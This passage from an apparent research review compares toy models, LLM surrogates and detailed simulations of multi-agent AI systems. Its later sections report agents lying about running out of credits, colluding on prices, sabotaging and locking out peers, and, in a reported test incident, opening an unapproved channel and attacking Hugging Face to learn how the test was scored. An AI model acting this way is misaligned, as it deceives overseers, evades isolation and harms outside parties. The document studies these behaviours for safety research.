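A group led from MIT keeps the language model but asks it far fewer questions. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic with what they call LLM archetypes. An archetype is a type of agent, such as women of a certain age and income. The method works as follows:

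1. Describe the archetype and the current situation to the language model, and ask whether this person would go to work.
2. Repeat the question several times, and use the share of "yes" answers as a probability.
3. Let each agent of that type make its own random choice with that probability.

In one test, they needed only about 400 queries to generate weekly decisions for the whole city. They asked each question three times, so the estimated probability could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true probability of going to work is 0.9, all three answers will be "yes" 73% of the time, and every agent of that archetype will then go to work. This resembles Itkin's community signals, because a poor estimate affects the whole archetype. Using more archetypes or asking more questions reduces the error, but adding more agents does not.

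Chopra and colleagues compared archetypes with two alternatives. One used 8.4 million agents with hand-written rules. The other used 300 agents, each with its own query, and scaled the results up to the city. The table gives the mean squared error of each method's forecasts.

| Agents | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million, archetypes | 25 | 95 |
| 8.4 million, fixed rules | 41 | 2,915 |
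| 300, individual queries | 57 | 4,312 |

Chopra (2025), in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025*, concludes that scale often matters more than the sophistication of individual agents when researchers model whole populations. The comparison supports this for an epidemic, which 300 people can hardly represent, but it is less clear whether this holds for other subjects. The comparison covers only one city over a few months, and GPT-3.5 may have learned from its training data how New Yorkers behaved in the pandemic, a problem Chopra and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test a fitted rule like Itkin's, so we can't tell whether the language model was still needed once it had answered a few hundred questions.

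### Comparing surrogates with full simulations

The best test of a surrogate is to compare it with the full simulation. Guan and colleagues did this for Light Society with 10,000 agents, using their neural network to replace anywhere from none to all of the language model's decisions. Opinions changed similarly over time in every case.

Repeated runs also gave very similar results. With a billion agents, the share holding each opinion varied by at most 0.006% of its average across five runs. With a million agents, some of which used a live language model, it varied by up to 0.34%. Random variation should be about 32 times as large in a population a thousand times smaller, and here it was 38 to 56 times as large. This consistency doesn't show that the results were accurate, because all the runs with a billion agents used the same neural network. If the network misrepresented how people change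 their minds, every run had the same error.

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *APS*. Over eight rounds, their agents reacted to news of a chemical attack on a subway, taking into account their own previous decision and their neighbours' decisions. The full simulation with 10 million agents required 80 million calls to a language model and took nearly ten days. The team compared it with a surrogate adapted from Light Society, measuring the difference between the final distributions of opinion on a scale where 0 means identical.

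| Agents | Surrogate | Zheng and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.179 | 0.021 |
| 1 million | 0.223 | 0.062 |
| 10 million | 0.264 | 0.094 |

The surrogate's error grew with the population, even though it was trained on a thousand times as many answers at 10 million agents as at 10,000. This fits Itkin's claim that errors need not shrink when agents respond to their neighbours and remember the past. But Zheng and colleagues switched to a different language model at 1 million agents, so the result isn't a clean test of that claim. The increase was small between 10,000 and 100,000 agents, where the model was the same.

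Zheng and colleagues' own method queries the language model about representative agents in every round and applies the answers to similar agents. It also queries a random sample of the remaining agents and uses any discrepancies to correct the totals. In a test with 10,000 agents and a fixed number of queries, the correction reduced the error from 0.075 to 0.019. Surrogates can also do well if they are updated during the simulation. One that they tested this way with 10,000 agents had an error of 0.017, compared with 0.011 for their own method with the same query budget. So it seems wise to keep querying the language model about a small random sample of agents while a surrogate runs.

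### New actions and replication

A fitted rule can only produce actions that the researcher included. Itkin's households can work and spend, but they can't go on strike, lend each other money or start a business. The original Smallville agents planned their days and talked about whatever they liked, but in his version they only decide whether to tell someone about the party and whether to attend. A rule fitted to how often agents in the AI Village contacted charities couldn't have produced their false claim that one of the charities was using their product.

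Archetypes have a similar limit, since Chopra and colleagues ask only yes-or-no questions. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit in *MF-LLM* by simplifying what agents read instead. Each agent still uses a language model and can write anything, but it reads a short summary of what the population has been saying, kept up to date by a second language model, rather than individual messages. On data from the Chinese social network Weibo, this method, with additional training, produced responses 47% closer to real ones than methods without a summary did. Mi and colleagues still sorted the responses into categories such as angry or calm to compare them, so their test might not have detected a new kind of behaviour.

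Surrogates have a serious limit for anyone worried about what AI agents might do unexpectedly. A surrogate can show how a known behaviour spreads through a large population, but someone has to observe the behaviour first. It also stops being reliable if agents learn a new strategy during the simulation, because the researcher fitted the surrogate to their earlier decisions.

There also seems to be no independent replication of Itkin's results as of October 2026. He works alone, without an institution, and his preprint is only three months old. He wrote down many of his predictions in advance but, as he acknowledges, added them to his public records together with the results, so the records don't show which came first. He has published his code and the language models' decisions, and collecting new decisions would cost only a few dollars. A stronger test would check both simplifications at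 once by running live agents in groups of, say, 50, 200 and 800, once with a global signal and once with community signals, and comparing each group with the fitted model's prediction.

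## The case for running detailed simulations first

A toy model, like a fitted rule, can't produce an action that its maker left out. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to start with experiments that resemble a real deployment of AI agents as closely as possible, and then build simple models of whatever they observe.

### Finding out what to prove

Suppose a researcher lets a thousand agents trade, negotiate and write contracts for a month, and a handful of them end up with most of the resources. The researcher now has a result to explain, and can look for a simple model in which it has to happen. Someone who started with the simple model might never have thought to include contracts. Some patterns may have no tractable model, but people can still learn to recognise them by watching simulations. Armed forces have run wargames for more than a century, partly because calculations leave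 out too much.

Running detailed simulations first works better for studying AI agents than for studying people. Language models that stand in for a city's residents may behave quite differently from them, but a researcher simulating coding agents can use the same models that companies deploy.

Supporters of this approach admit that researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible starting conditions, that a short experiment may not resemble years of real use, and that realistic features such as open internet access can be dangerous. They argue that the methods will improve only with practice, and that companies will deploy the agents anyway.

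Edmonds, who worried about models that are never tested against evidence, had earlier made a similar case with Scott Moss in *From KISS to KIDS* (2004). They proposed replacing "keep it simple, stupid" (KISS) with "keep it descriptive, stupid" (KIDS). They argued that a modeller should start with the most straightforward description of the target, using all the available evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplify only when the model and the evidence justify it. They illustrated this with a simulation of household water use in which neighbours influence one another.

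Starting with a detailed simulation can help researchers avoid settling on the wrong explanation. Suppose agents stay honest because they expect their operators to read the logs. A researcher who has only a gossip model might adjust it until it fits and never think about logs. With a descriptive model that includes both gossip and logs, the researcher could remove each in turn and see which one matters.

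Simplifying is harder when the agents are language models. A researcher can't delete an LLM agent's habit of trusting polite messages the way Edmonds and Moss could delete a rule from their simulation. Researchers can still switch off parts of the environment, which in Emergence World might include memory, tools, voting, live news and the need to earn energy. But these five parts make 32 combinations, so running each combination ten times would take 320 runs of 15 days each. Testing the parts one at a time would take only 60 runs, but would miss effects that depend on two parts together.

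### What pretrained agents bring with them

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of LLM agents need new theory because the agents already know a great deal about social life. The paper contrasts LLM agents with reinforcement learning agents, which start almost blank and learn to cooperate by trial and error. An LLM agent has absorbed human habits of negotiating, apologising and deferring before it meets another agent. Its behaviour then depends on both this background and the situation, much as psychologists think human behaviour depends on both personality and circumstances.

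The argument also counts against many toy models. The rules of the simple naming game contain no social knowledge, which is partly why it failed to predict which letter would win. But Flint and colleagues corrected much of this problem by measuring how each language model responded and putting the measurements into equations. Pretrained knowledge is therefore a good reason to distrust invented rules, but a weaker reason to start with a large simulation.

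The case for running detailed simulations first is stronger if some of this knowledge affects behaviour only in situations that a short test can't reproduce, such as a long feud or a shortage. Even so, Ferrarotti and colleagues want researchers to develop theory alongside controlled experiments and better measurements. They point out that researchers can replay an LLM agent's conversation with one message changed, which nobody can do with people.

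### Systems that have to be run

Another argument is that some systems offer no shortcut to running the simulation. The standard example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live squares changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into a predictable state with 116 live squares.

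We can put an upper limit on the number of live squares without running the simulation. A pattern in the Game of Life can spread by at most one square per step in each direction, so one that starts in a three-by-three block must still fit inside a 2,209-by-2,209 block after 1,103 steps. That gives a limit of about 4.9 million live squares, which is correct but about 42,000 times the true figure.

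Real societies may be similar. Averages predict a lot when people act independently, but not during a bank run, when each withdrawal causes others. AI agents that read the same news and react within seconds could produce such cascades more often.

But the Game of Life is about as simple as a model can be. It shows that researchers sometimes have to run a model to learn what it does, but it doesn't show that the model has to be realistic. They can run a simple model thousands of times, as they have with the naming game and Axelrod's second tournament.

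A related objection, and a harder one to answer, is that every toy model in the earlier sections starts with N agents and so fixes in advance what counts as an agent. It isn't obvious whether a person with five AI assistants is one agent or six, or whether a hundred copies of one language model count as a hundred agents. The answer can change the result. The majority of 11 voters in Wu and Xiao's simulation was right 75% of the time because the voters erred independently. If they had been copies that always made the same mistakes, the majority would have been right only 60% of the time, the same as each voter alone.

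This objection also applies to detailed simulations, because their designers also decide how many agents to create and where one ends and another begins. But researchers with a detailed record might at least notice that a group has begun to act as a unit, whereas with a toy model they would have to think of that possibility in advance.

### Cheap experiments as a way to find theories

Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, propose a compromise in which a researcher starts with a simple theory, has LLM agents act it out, and varies the setting to look for new mechanisms or conditions under which the theory fails. They say such experiments cannot falsify a theory about people, and promising results still need testing on people.

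They tried this on a search game. Five players face five mountains, of which three hide a topaz, one a ruby and one a diamond. Each player chooses a mountain, everyone sees what the chosen mountains contained, and then they choose again. Players who pick the same mountain don't have to share its gem. In an earlier experiment, people earned less when they knew from the start where the ruby was than when they knew nothing.

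To see why, suppose a topaz is worth 1, the ruby 6 and the diamond 10. A player who knows where the ruby is can take it twice and earn 12. A player who tries another mountain earns an average of 3.25 in the first round and 7 in the second, because the player returns to the ruby unless the diamond has turned up. The total is only 10.25, so everyone takes the ruby and the group earns 60. If nobody knows where any of the gems are, it makes sense for each player to try a different mountain. The group then earns 19 in the first round and 50 in the second, for a total of 69.

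GPT-4 agents showed the same pattern in 500 rounds. When Tranchero and colleagues increased the group to as many as 30 agents, the agents still gathered on the ruby. Asked why, some mentioned that many others had already chosen it. Tranchero and colleagues suggest social conformity as a new mechanism. But the calculation already implies that every self-interested agent will take the ruby, however many players there are, so we can't tell from these choices whether conformity also played a part. When agents had to share a gem, they stopped herding. This also follows from the calculation, since a fifth of a ruby is worth only 1.2.

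When groups of people knew where the ruby was, they still found the diamond in about 45% of rounds, sometimes because a player was bored, but the GPT-4 agents almost never did. A simulation can therefore match people's average earnings fairly well and still get their rate of discovery badly wrong.

### Emergence World

The best evidence for running detailed simulations first would be an important result that no existing simple model predicted. Emergence World is a good place to look for one, because its agents had many tools and 15 days to use them.

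Its most discussed result is that agents behaved differently in a mixed population. Four of the worlds each had ten agents running a single language model, with a different model in each world, and the fifth had ten agents running a mixture of the four models. The table shows the percentage of actions that were violence, theft or arson.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | In its own world | In the mixed world |
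|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

A simple model of conformity would have predicted the direction of all four changes. If agents imitate those around them, violent agents should become less violent in mixed groups, and peaceful ones slightly more violent. But the model would not have predicted that Grok's rate would fall by more than 90% while Gemini's hardly changed.

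The evidence for any general claim is thin. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each condition "several times", but they give no number in their account of the method and report only one run of each. Claude's rate started at zero, so it could only rise, and an unusually high rate tends to fall when someone measures it again. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 offences. The Grok-only world lasted about four days, so its figure covers a much shorter period than the mixed world's.

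On the company's website, Akkil and colleagues say the change in Claude's behaviour suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. That may be true, but this run is weak evidence for it, because the change comes from three offences in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. If one of the 12 Claude agents in the two worlds was going to break the rules whichever world it was in, the chance that it would be one of the two in the mixed world is 2/12, or 17%.

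Two other results make a better case for detailed simulations. The Claude-only world had no crime, but its agents repeatedly told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down, even though the ledger showed they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other world. Economists have models in which people lie when nobody can check, so a theorist could have predicted this. But someone who modelled only theft and violence would have called this world safe.

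The GPT-5-mini agents all died within a week because they didn't do enough to earn the energy they needed. Almost anyone building a toy model of the town would have assumed that agents try to survive. These observations don't show how common either behaviour is, but each gives a theorist an assumption to reconsider.

### Groups of coding agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. They shared a forum and a code repository, and proposed changes for the group to merge into the main version. All the games were bad. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposals merged fell steeply as the number of agents grew. In groups of 80, Opus 4.6 agents made 980 proposals and completed few of them.

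Fred Brooks warned in 1975 that adding programmers to a project increases the number of pairs who have to coordinate, and a small model shows the same problem with AI agents. If any two agents have a 2% chance of making changes that clash, the probability that one agent's change clashes with none of the others is 83% (0.98⁹) in a group of ten, but only 20% (0.98⁷⁹) in a group of 80.

The toy model does not predict how agents will respond to this problem. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes by working almost entirely on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited one another's files and still merged most of their changes. Nobody could have derived these differences from the number of pairs. Anthropic doesn't state how many times it repeated each combination of model, prompt and group size, so the contrast between generations is more trustworthy than the exact curves.

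Old models also cover several of Anthropic's other findings. When agents shared a system for running jobs, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Economists would call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more, although everyone would be better off if they all took less.

Agents that sold identical goods agreed on minimum prices, and matched prices even without a private channel. This collusion is consistent with theory. Suppose n sellers share the full profit equally, and a seller who undercuts takes all of it once and gets nothing afterwards. If each round has a chance w of being followed by another, keeping to the agreement is at least as profitable as undercutting when w is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three sellers and 88% for eight. But competition is also consistent with the theory, so it took an experiment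 to find out which the agents would choose.

The agents were also very similar. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. Ferrarotti and colleagues doubt that interacting agents will behave uniformly, because small differences in their histories can lead groups to different outcomes. Anthropic also expects more variety in real deployments. But a toy model that treats agents' mistakes as independent would be badly wrong about a group like this one, and a modeler could easily make that assumption without noticing.

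Some of Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from a much smaller experiment. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They sabotaged one another, sometimes by locking the others out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end. A simple model of conflict would predict a struggle, but not this difference between the AI models.

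Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, with three agents working for four hours in each run. This took 1,440 agent-hours per model, one and a half times the 960 needed for a single 12-hour run with 80 agents, and produced an estimate with an uncertainty of a few percentage points.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

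The first step is unsurprising given the number of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a channel, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. METR found that agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one. But a modeller who assumed the test worked as designed would have left communication out of the model and concluded that 20,000 agents behave like one agent repeated 20,000 times.

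A detailed simulation might not have done better. The agents communicated through a service that they all used to install software, and the real test revealed this because it ran on the real system. A simulated test would have revealed it only if its designers had copied that service, including the feature that let agents see traces of one another.

Other parts of the incident are harder to derive from a simple model. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own success but gave the group information. This looks like altruism, which a model of self-interested agents would exclude, though some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. OpenAI has suggested another cause, which is that it had trained agents to work under a coordinator.

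Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that all of this was anticipated. He cites Lewis Hammond and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual member had. His point is fair, but they did not specify which agents would do this, through what channel or how fast. Their theory was stated in words, and a great many different incidents would have fitted it.

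The incident shows that agents do not always stay isolated when their operators intend them to. It does not establish how often isolation fails, especially since OpenAI had switched off some monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests.

It also leaves open how much the agents influenced one another. About 58% of those on the board joined the attack, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often agents with equally impossible tasks attacked outside systems without seeing the board, but METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board. Wu and Xiao's distinction between exposure and response shows which comparison is missing, although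 their audit was not written for incidents like this.

### Can anyone trust a detailed simulation?

Supporters of simple models reply that detailed simulations are hard to validate. When agents stand in for people, researchers can at least compare the results with human data, as Tranchero and colleagues did. When a simulation models AI agents themselves, it can use the real language model, but the tasks, tools and other parties may not be real. Researchers could use the simulation to predict what a deployed group will do, then check the prediction. Even if the prediction were right, the validation would be temporary. Coding agents went from abandoning most of their shared work to completing it within a few generations of models, so a simulation validated with last year's models could mislead researchers about this year's.

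Just measuring the outcome is difficult, even with a complete record of what happened. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for deception. It flagged 28 cases in the mixed world, but they could confirm only 12 from the records. Seven were false alarms, including accurate reports of real thefts, and nobody could check the other nine. For the Hugging Face incident, METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

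Results may also depend on the prompt, as the correlations in the reanalysis of EconAgent did. Anthropic, by contrast, found little difference between three prompts for its coding agents: one told them to form their own teams, one gave them fixed roles, and one appointed a chief executive. Researchers can learn whether the prompt matters only by trying several, which multiplies the number of runs.

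Most large simulations are run only a few times. Suppose a simulated society collapses in all three runs of an experiment. If the true chance of collapse were only 37%, all three runs would still collapse about 5% of the time. By the same 5% threshold, thirty collapses in thirty runs would put the true chance above about 90%. Three runs may be enough to show that collapse is possible, but a company deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to know how likely it is.

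Supporters of detailed simulation can fairly reply that toy models also need validation and that many never get it. Unlike with a detailed simulation, though, a researcher can vary every assumption of a toy model in an afternoon and find out which ones need evidence.

### Can the mechanisms be named in advance?

Both sides see a role for theory and experiments. Van Rooij and Baggio want the two to alternate, Tranchero and colleagues begin their simulations with a theory, and supporters of detailed experiments hope to prove general statements afterwards. The two sides mainly disagree about whether researchers can identify the important mechanisms before watching a realistic group.

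If researchers can guess in advance which behavior matters, starting with a large simulation is wasteful. A researcher who already suspects that agents will overuse a shared queue can model this with three agents. If researchers can't guess, a toy model will give them a precise answer to the wrong question, and nothing in the model will reveal the mistake.

The incidents and experiments suggest that the kinds of mechanism involved have often been known for a long time. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how supposedly isolated programs can pass information through something they share. People failed to foresee that this would matter in a particular test, with agents that had a reason to use it. A list of known mechanisms would have included the right one, but it might also have included a hundred others, and a small model can keep only one or two.

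It is also easy to find a toy model that fits once the result is known. The tragedy of the commons fits the flooded queue well, but that counts as a prediction only if someone applied it to the queue beforehand.

Running a simulation first may not reveal an unknown mechanism, either. If a behaviour arises in one run out of 50, there is about a 10% chance of seeing it in five runs. Detailed simulations are therefore good at revealing common unexpected behaviours, such as agents neglecting their own survival, but can easily miss rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

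Researchers could settle part of this dispute by checking how well they predict the results of detailed simulations. Before each run, they would list the mechanisms they expect to matter and say what each would look like in the data. Afterwards, people who had not written the list would pick out the most important results and count how many the researchers had predicted. The predictions would have to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "sellers will match each other's prices within ten rounds" rather than "agents may collude", which would fit almost any result.
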